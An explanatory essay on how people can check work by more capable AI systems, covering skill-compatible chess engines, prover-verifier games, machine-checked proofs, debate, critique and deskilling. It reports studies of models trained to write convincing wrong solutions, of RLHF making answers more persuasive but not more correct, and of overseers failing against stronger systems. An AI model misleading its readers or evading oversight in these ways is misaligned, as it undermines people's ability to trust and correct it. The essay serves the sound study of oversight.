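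A system that adapts to its user can also mislead her without any harmful intent. It can use information about her beliefs to explain a point clearly, or to choose an argument she won't question. Both would make her feel that she understood. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, even explanations that weren't tailored to anyone made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

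For this reason, the measures Kim and colleagues propose matter more than whether a user says she has learned something. One is whether she can predict what the model will do in new cases, such as which of two answers it will rate more highly. Another is whether her own results improve, as when a chess player's rating rises.

Neither measure alone would show that *adapting* to the user had helped, since a clear lesson might work for everybody. A simple test would be to pair up learners and have half the pairs swap lessons. Everyone would receive a lesson the model had tailored to a real person, but only half would receive their own. If both groups learned equally well, the model's picture of the user would not have helped them learn.

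### The best move to hand to a weaker partner

A system can also adapt through its actions, without explaining anything. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tested this in two forms of team chess. Each team had a strong member and a weak one, usually Maia, a program trained to imitate human players. They mostly used a version that imitates players at about the 20th percentile on the website Lichess.

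In the *tag-team* format, a coin toss before each move decides which teammate makes it, and the teammates can't consult each other. In *hand and brain*, which people also play, the strong teammate names a type of piece and the weak one chooses a move with a piece of that type.

The tag-team format explains why a strong engine may be a bad partner. Suppose it has two possible moves, with these chances of winning (the figures are only an illustration):

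| Move | If the strong player makes the team's next move | If the weak player makes it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B | 80% | 70% | 75% |

An engine that expects to play the whole game itself may choose a move that depends on a follow-up only a strong player would find. If a weaker partner has an even chance of making the team's next move, the engine should choose a move that the partner can follow up.

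The researchers built three kinds of engine to take this into account:

- The *tree* engine searches ahead using Maia's own predictions and evaluations, so it expects future moves to be the kind Maia would play.
- The *expector* works out what will probably happen under each possible result of the next two coin tosses, and picks the move with the best average. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
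- The *attuned* engine is a version of Leela, the engine that learned by playing itself, with further training on games in which Leela and Maia played as a team.

All three beat a standard version of Leela when both sides had a Maia partner. The expector did best at tag team, scoring 66.5%, and the tree engine did best at hand and brain, scoring about 60%. In ordinary chess against Leela, the expector scored only 14% and the tree engine 0.5%. On its own, the expector was about 315 Elo points weaker than Leela, but its team was about 120 points stronger than Leela's team. Weakness alone doesn't explain this, because teams with Maia as the senior partner did not do as well.

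Hamade and colleagues traced the expector's advantage to individual moves. Each of the expector's own moves lowered its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But each move by its Maia partner lowered that chance by only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for the identical Maia on Leela's team. On average, the expector's moves were therefore 0.21 points worse than Leela's, but its partner's were 0.84 points better than those of Leela's partner.

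Some of that difference came from the engines learning to set traps for the weak player on the opposing team, rather than from helping their own partners. At tag team, the attuned engine had no more immediate helping effect than Leela, though it did trick the opponent's Maia. At hand and brain, the winning tree engine led its partner to play slightly worse moves than the partner would have chosen unaided, and it seems to have won by provoking more mistakes from the other side. A doctor working with an AI has no weak opponent for it to trick, so only the helping effects are relevant to her.

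The engines also had unusually accurate models of their partners. When Hamade and colleagues tested the expector with models of 23 individual Lichess players, while it assumed a generic player of similar strength, its median score fell from 66.5% to 53.3%. It still won significantly more than half the points in 18 of the 23 cases. When they replaced Maia with a weakened version of Stockfish that was about as strong but played in a different style, engines designed for Maia lost. An adaptive system evidently needs information about its partner's playing style as well as their rating.

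Overestimating the partner's strength was safer than underestimating it. Engines built for a stronger Maia still worked with the weaker one, but the reverse was not always true. The researchers suspect that engines built for weak players take more risks to set traps, which backfire when nobody falls for them.

These experiments included no humans, so any benefit to human partners is an extrapolation. They also don't show that a weak partner adds anything. The rules required both teams to include one, and Leela would almost certainly have beaten every team if it had played all the moves itself. This kind of adaptation is useful when a person will be involved anyway, as when a self-driving car has to hand control back to its driver.

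### Solutions a weaker reader can check

Written solutions raise a similar problem, because the most reliable way for a model to get the right answer may produce a solution that nobody can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI showed this with grade-school maths in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). When they rewarded a model only for correct final answers, it became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right, became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

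The remedy was a game between two language models. A large *prover* writes solutions and a smaller *verifier* judges them. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earns one for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

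The sneaky role stops the verifier from relying on superficial signs of quality, which a wrong solution can imitate. As the verifier gets harder to fool, the helpful prover has to make its steps easy to check. In theory, a perfect outcome is one where the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts all of them, while rejecting every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

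The verifier stood in for a human reader during training, and the benefit carried over to people. Over successive rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, those solutions were as legible as the original model's and more often correct. The contractors worked under a time limit, so this was a test of quick checking. They might have coped with the worse solutions if they had been given more time.

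The model trained to give answers that were both correct and legible was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the two models' accuracy at 60% and 80%, respectively.

Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how much harm an undetected mistake does. Let a right answer be worth 1, a rejected answer 0, and an accepted wrong answer −c. If the reader can't check the 80% model at all, its answers are worth 0.8 − 0.2c on average. If she catches every error by the 60% model, its answers are worth 0.6. The less accurate model is then better when c is greater than 1, meaning that a missed error does more harm than a right answer does good. Real readers fall somewhere between these extremes, so the break-even value of c would usually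 be higher.

The gap between the two models also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing budget. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but not very legible. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both failures. If the models' relative sizes did cause them, a reader can be too far behind a system for this method to help, though nobody knows how far that is for people.

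The game also trains a model, called the sneaky prover, to write misleading solutions. In later rounds, its mistakes became subtler and contractors caught fewer of them, but this result comes from a pilot that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

Kim and Lee avoid the legibility tax by separating solving a problem from making the solution easy to check. A solver is trained only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution for the verifier and must keep the same final answer. The translator is rewarded for convincing the verifier when the solver is right and penalized for convincing it when the solver is wrong. In their experiment, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions scored 56.9%, so legibility training barely reduced accuracy.

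Kim and Lee's version of the original game scored only 22.3%, a far bigger loss than OpenAI reported. They note that its prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of the difference. They also ran no tests with people, so it's unclear whether the translated solutions, which became shorter and more structured, would be easier for anyone to check.

A translated solution, like other explanations written for a reader, may not show how the solver reached its answer. This matters when the reader can't check the argument. Both methods also depend on problems with known answers, because without them nobody could label the wrong solutions for the verifier.

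## Checking work that people could not have produced

A person who cannot follow a system's argument may still be able to confirm its result, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. How much easier depends on the kind of work.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Finding the factors of 8,051 by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes takes 23 attempts, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number with the equivalent of about 2,700 years of work by one processor core. A phone can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second, and the person checking the result doesn't need to know how the researchers found them.

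Many claims can't be checked so easily. If an AI recommends a chess move as the best available, there is no short calculation that confirms it. If it reports that a program never crashes, a million successful runs would not prove the claim, though one crash would refute it.

*Formal proof* makes some of these claims easy to check. A person or model writes a statement and every step of its proof in a strict language such as Lean or Rocq. A *proof checker* then tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense along the way, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program, so experts can examine it closely and then trust its results without trusting whoever wrote the proof.

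Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, and other mathematicians needed months to verify it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A person who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to finish it. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem by then, so the Lean proof added assurance about a known result.

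Most work gets a weaker check than this. Suppose an AI writes a program that sorts lists. A machine could check a proof that the program sorts every possible list correctly. A tester could run the program on a thousand lists, which would check only those lists and others like them. Or a programmer could read the code and decide that it looks right, but that check is only as reliable as the programmer's judgment. The rest of this section covers these three grades of checking in order: by machine against a formal statement, by test or reproduction, and by human judgment alone.

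### Two machine-checked proofs

An *operator* moves every point of a space in a way that respects addition and scaling, as a rotation does. A rotation of ordinary space leaves one line, its axis, in place. The *invariant subspace problem* is whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, must leave some smaller flat piece in place, other than the zero point. In December 2026 Anthropic released a proof that the answer is no. The proof constructs an operator with no such piece.

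The *matrix multiplication exponent* measures how fast the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications, so its exponent is 3. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts how Volker Strassen lowered the best known exponent to about 2.81 in 1969 and how later researchers reached 2.371 by 2024. Many expected the true value to be 2. In November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that it is exactly 9/4.

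| | Invariant subspace problem | Matrix multiplication exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Who posed the problem | Mathematicians, decades ago | Computer scientists, following Strassen's 1969 result |
| Who found the argument | An internal Claude model | An internal OpenAI model |
| Who or what confirmed it | Anthropic's researchers, Lean, and an outside rebuild that passed three checkers | Lean and an outside rebuild that passed two checkers; people also re-proved the upper bound |
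| What people now understand | The construction, which a mathematician has explained step by step | The faster method well; the proof that nothing beats it only in outline |

The outside rebuild of the Claude proof comes from Go Check Yourself, a little-known website that audits AI-written mathematics. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes running the proof through checkers written in three different programming languages, which makes it unlikely that a bug in one of them let a false step through. The auditors also deliberately left out an axiom that the proof uses from the input to one checker, which rejected the input, as it should have.

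The check matters more because two 2023 preprints by human mathematicians claimed the opposite, that every such operator leaves a smaller piece in place. A non-specialist could not have decided between those arguments and Claude's by reading them. Go Check Yourself concludes that both preprints are wrong unless there is a fault in Lean or in its library of definitions.

People came to understand this proof quickly. Within days the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a self-contained walkthrough of Claude's construction.

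The matrix result is a more mixed case, consisting of a method that achieves 9/4 and a proof that no method can do better. OpenAI released the method in early October. By Maier's account, Rafael Pass then gave an independent proof, and other researchers extended the result to every field (every number system of the relevant kind). *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained it to other specialists before the end of the month. People took a few weeks to understand a method they had failed to find in more than fifty years of trying.

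The second half is harder to follow. The 111-page paper argues by contradiction. It assumes a faster algorithm exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the items in a list are different. This would eventually make the network smaller than a separate result allows. The details depend on companion papers that are also new.

Lean's check doesn't cover everything in the paper. Maier notes that the formal version leaves out division, although the paper's main theorem allows it. This hardly affects the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that algorithms over infinite fields can avoid division without raising it. The check also doesn't cover the minimum number of operations that the paper gives for each size of matrix. When Maier wrote on 30 November, nobody outside OpenAI had reported running the check. By 5 December someone had, according to Go Check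 Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026).

OpenAI describes its collection of AI-written mathematics as "raw research data". In October it withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry because of a sign error. None of the three had a formal proof, which would have let a proof checker look for sign errors that a tired reader can miss.

### What the checker did not notice

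Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, read the matrix paper after its release and found a second discovery in it. While proving its main theorem, the model had also proved a lower limit on the size of any circuit that tests whether all the items in a list are different. Earlier limits for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to the length of the list. Researchers had been trying since the early 1970s to prove one that grows faster, as the new one does. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a report in New Scientist, says that OpenAI had not flagged the result anywhere in the paper.

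Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" and said researchers did not yet understand how the model had arrived at the limit. He was still confident that it was correct, because getting from the part Lean had checked to the circuit result takes only a little extra mathematics. Go Check Yourself has since supplied that step in Lean, starting from OpenAI's result about networks.

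So two people added something to a proof they could not have produced and did not fully understand. They knew which open questions the field cared about and recognised the answer to one. A proof checker can't do this because it only tests whether the steps follow. Another AI model might have managed it if someone had asked it to search the paper for unannounced results, so the episode is only weak evidence that the job requires people. Faisal paraphrases Zamir as saying that deciding which ideas matter is a job for people "at least for now".

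### Whether the proof is of the right statement

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement requires what people wanted. Suppose the statement for the sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

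The audit of the invariant subspace proof checked for this kind of mistake. The problem concerns *closed* subspaces, which contain every point that their own points get arbitrarily close to. Without that condition the answer changes, because every operator leaves some subspace in place. Applying the operator repeatedly to any point other than zero, then taking every finite combination of that point and the results, gives a subspace that the operator never moves anything out of and that is too small to fill the whole space. When Go Check Yourself deleted the condition from the formal statement, Claude's proof no longer passed. The auditors also confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had already found operators on some of the more general Banach spaces in the 1980s that leave no closed subspace in place except zero and the whole space, so a proof about those spaces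 would not have been new.

Someone checking the statement needs to know what a closed subspace is, but doesn't need to follow the proof or know how Claude found the operator. The statement is usually short even when the proof is very long. Maier found OpenAI's file with the formal statement for the matrix result brief and readable.

Mathematicians settled what these terms mean long ago, but software rarely comes with an agreed statement of what it should do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026. The libraries' existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and check for crashes, determined what to prove. As OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации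 существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains, software converted each test into a formal statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure, and Claude then proved it. The proofs total about 180 million lines. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in the widely used library libexpat.

These results are impressive, but they have precise limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 specified entry points into the libraries and assume a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most laptops and phones use other kinds of processor, for which the compiled code is different. More importantly, a program that doesn't crash can still be wrong. For example, an image library that turned every photograph black would meet the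 no-crash standard. Someone who reads only that Claude "verified" a library could easily overestimate what Claude proved.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading the word "verified" can be. They reproduced an earlier system in which a language model writes code together with a proof for the checker Dafny. On a set of simple programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples. But 94.7% of the accepted samples contained no statement about what the output should be, and only 1.9% tied the proof to a separately written specification. The examples given to the model had not asked for such statements, so Vempaty and colleagues blame the way researchers report acceptance rates rather than the system.

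They then used their own stricter system, which requires every proof to refer to the specification. Of the programs it verified, 11.5% on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. This can happen when the specification is too weak. In their illustration, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification accepts any number that isn't negative. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program returns 0, and Dafny accepts it.

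A specification can also be too strict. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of work, includes a case in which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote "less than" where it needed "less than or equal to", which ruled out valid inputs. A proof based on that specification would have been sound but would not have covered those inputs.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Their company sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but the failure rates above also suggest it. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* raises the concern that *writing* a good specification may take an expert even with an AI's help. It also allows that AI could reduce the practice someone needs, say from 80 hours to 20, but nobody seems to have measured the reduction.

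### Tests and reproductions

A result with no formal proof may still be easy to reproduce. A recent example concerns the elliptic curves behind ECDSA, a widely used standard for digital signatures. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the "seed" numbers that define these curves and never explained where it got them, so some people suspected a backdoor. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available explanation was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had scrambled a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Amateur investigators spent years on that theory.

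An internal Claude model solved the problem in under half an hour. The seeds had come from an ordinary random number generator, which someone had started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the Anthropic employee who posed the problem did not mention the sentence theory. Leaving it out may have been the most useful thing a person did, though nobody has reported giving the model the same problem with the theory included.

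*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, checked it by writing his own version of the procedure. His program starts the generator at a given second, tries each run of 20 bytes as a seed and rejects those that don't give a valid curve. It produced the published seeds.

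The two years contain about 63 million seconds, and all the seeds Valsorda lists turn up within the first 7,026 attempts after a starting time, which gives about 440 billion candidates. A seed has 160 bits, so the chance that an unrelated seed would appear among them is less than one in 10³⁶. This reproduction is not a proof, but for practical purposes it leaves no room for doubt.

Valsorda's check also answered the question people cared about most, whether the seeds could have been chosen to plant a weakness. Researchers had described a way to do this that would need about 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed, or roughly 10²¹ options. Someone who could pick any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable curves, would have barely 30 bits, or about a billion options. But the procedure yields about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and no one has yet found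 a good explanation for the missing ones.

Attempts to rebuild a video game's source code from its finished program are equally easy to check. Programmers write source code, which usually stays secret, and a compiler turns it into machine code. Volunteers try to write new source code that compiles into the same machine code, and a computer can compare the two versions byte by byte. Teams used to spend years on one game. *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026), an article by the technology site TechSpot, explains that the work suits AI agents because they can check every attempt automatically against the original.

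A perfect match covers the entire program, while a person who plays the rebuilt game for a weekend tests only what she happens to do. But names and comments leave no trace in the machine code, so the comparison ignores them, and source code that matches perfectly may still be almost impossible for a person to read. The comparison also requires an original. An AI-written imitation of an office program has no original bytes to match, so its makers can test only the features they think to try.

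### When only judgment is left

Much important work, such as a legal strategy, a policy proposal or the long-term investment plan discussed earlier, cannot be stated formally or tested quickly. Someone has to read it and decide whether it is good, and training can make that harder. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared a model before and after standard training on human approval. The training made its answers more convincing but not more correct. People who had a few minutes to judge each answer accepted wrong ones more often after the training, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks.

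One response is to train models to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes another, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. This could help even a judge who is much weaker than the debaters. Suppose the debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers. Each then has to give a total for each half of the numbers, and they must disagree about at least one half. They split that half again, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up.

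Few real arguments divide this cleanly, so the idea needs experiments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were 88% accurate with a debate and 60% accurate without one. Weaker models acting as judges were 76% accurate with a debate and 48% accurate without one.

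Those judges could have answered the questions themselves if they had read the story. A judge facing a more capable system often has all the relevant information and still can't tell which answer is right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied that situation in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weak models in place of human judges and adding tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. On every kind of task, judges were more accurate with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. But when no text was hidden from the judges, those who heard a debate did not reliably do better than those who answered the question alone. Stronger debaters made judges modestly more accurate.

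More recently, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) also found that debate helped people more than a single adviser did. Participants judged disputed claims about COVID-19, and those who heard two AI systems argue opposite sides were about ten percentage points more accurate than those who heard a single AI adviser. The gain was smaller among people who began with sceptical views.

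How well oversight holds up as the gap in ability grows is the subject of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had models of different strengths play four games that pit an overseer against a system trying to get past it. They measured general ability on an Elo scale like the one used in chess, fitted curves to the results, and estimated what would happen if trusted models oversaw slightly stronger ones in a chain. With a gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final system, they estimate these success rates:

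| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. Oversight succeeded much more often in debate than in the other games, but it still failed about half the time, which is too often to rely on for a dangerous decision. The figures come from particular games in which models oversaw other models, so applying them to human judges is an extrapolation.

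Critique may be the more practical tool. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to criticize AI-written code. It caught more bugs than people OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. When people worked with the critic, they caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. The people helped by throwing out false alarms, which is easier than finding bugs. A reader can check a complaint such as "this line fails when the list is empty" by running the code, so a good critic can turn a question of judgment into a test. That isn't possible for a complaint that an investment plan is too optimistic about the next twenty years.

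### Whether enough people will keep the skill to check

All of this depends on people who can read a formal statement, write a good test or recognise a false alarm. Most of them learned how by doing the work themselves, and AI is now taking over some of that work. Claude finished the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when a community of mathematicians was two years into its own attempt. In October 2026, decomp.dev, a website where people who rebuild games meet, announced that it was closing. According to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026), it blamed AI for breaking the community side of the hobby.

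For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all the respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the figure might well be higher now.

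The survey measures expectations. It doesn't show that anyone has left or become worse at mathematics, and people who were anxious about AI may have been more likely to respond. Someone who leaves a university for a company that writes formal specifications might get better at checking work. Still, if many of the 70% leave mathematics altogether, fewer people will be able to do what Zamir and Williams did with the matrix paper.

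More direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. It compared only examinations done *without* the tool, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

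The study was not randomized, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. The study measured how well doctors found growths alone, not how well they judged the AI's suggestions. But the two skills are connected, because a doctor who no longer notices a growth unaided won't notice when the AI has missed it. The doctors were still doing many examinations without the tool, so if AI did cause the decline, that practice was not enough to prevent it.

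Professional Go players, by contrast, seem to have become more skilled, since their moves improved after superhuman programs appeared. One plausible reason is that they study with the program but compete without it, so they have to learn from it and soon find out whether they have. The Polish doctors had a tool that pointed out growths while they worked, and nobody tested them afterwards on how well they could spot growths without it. No study has yet compared these two ways of using AI in the same profession.
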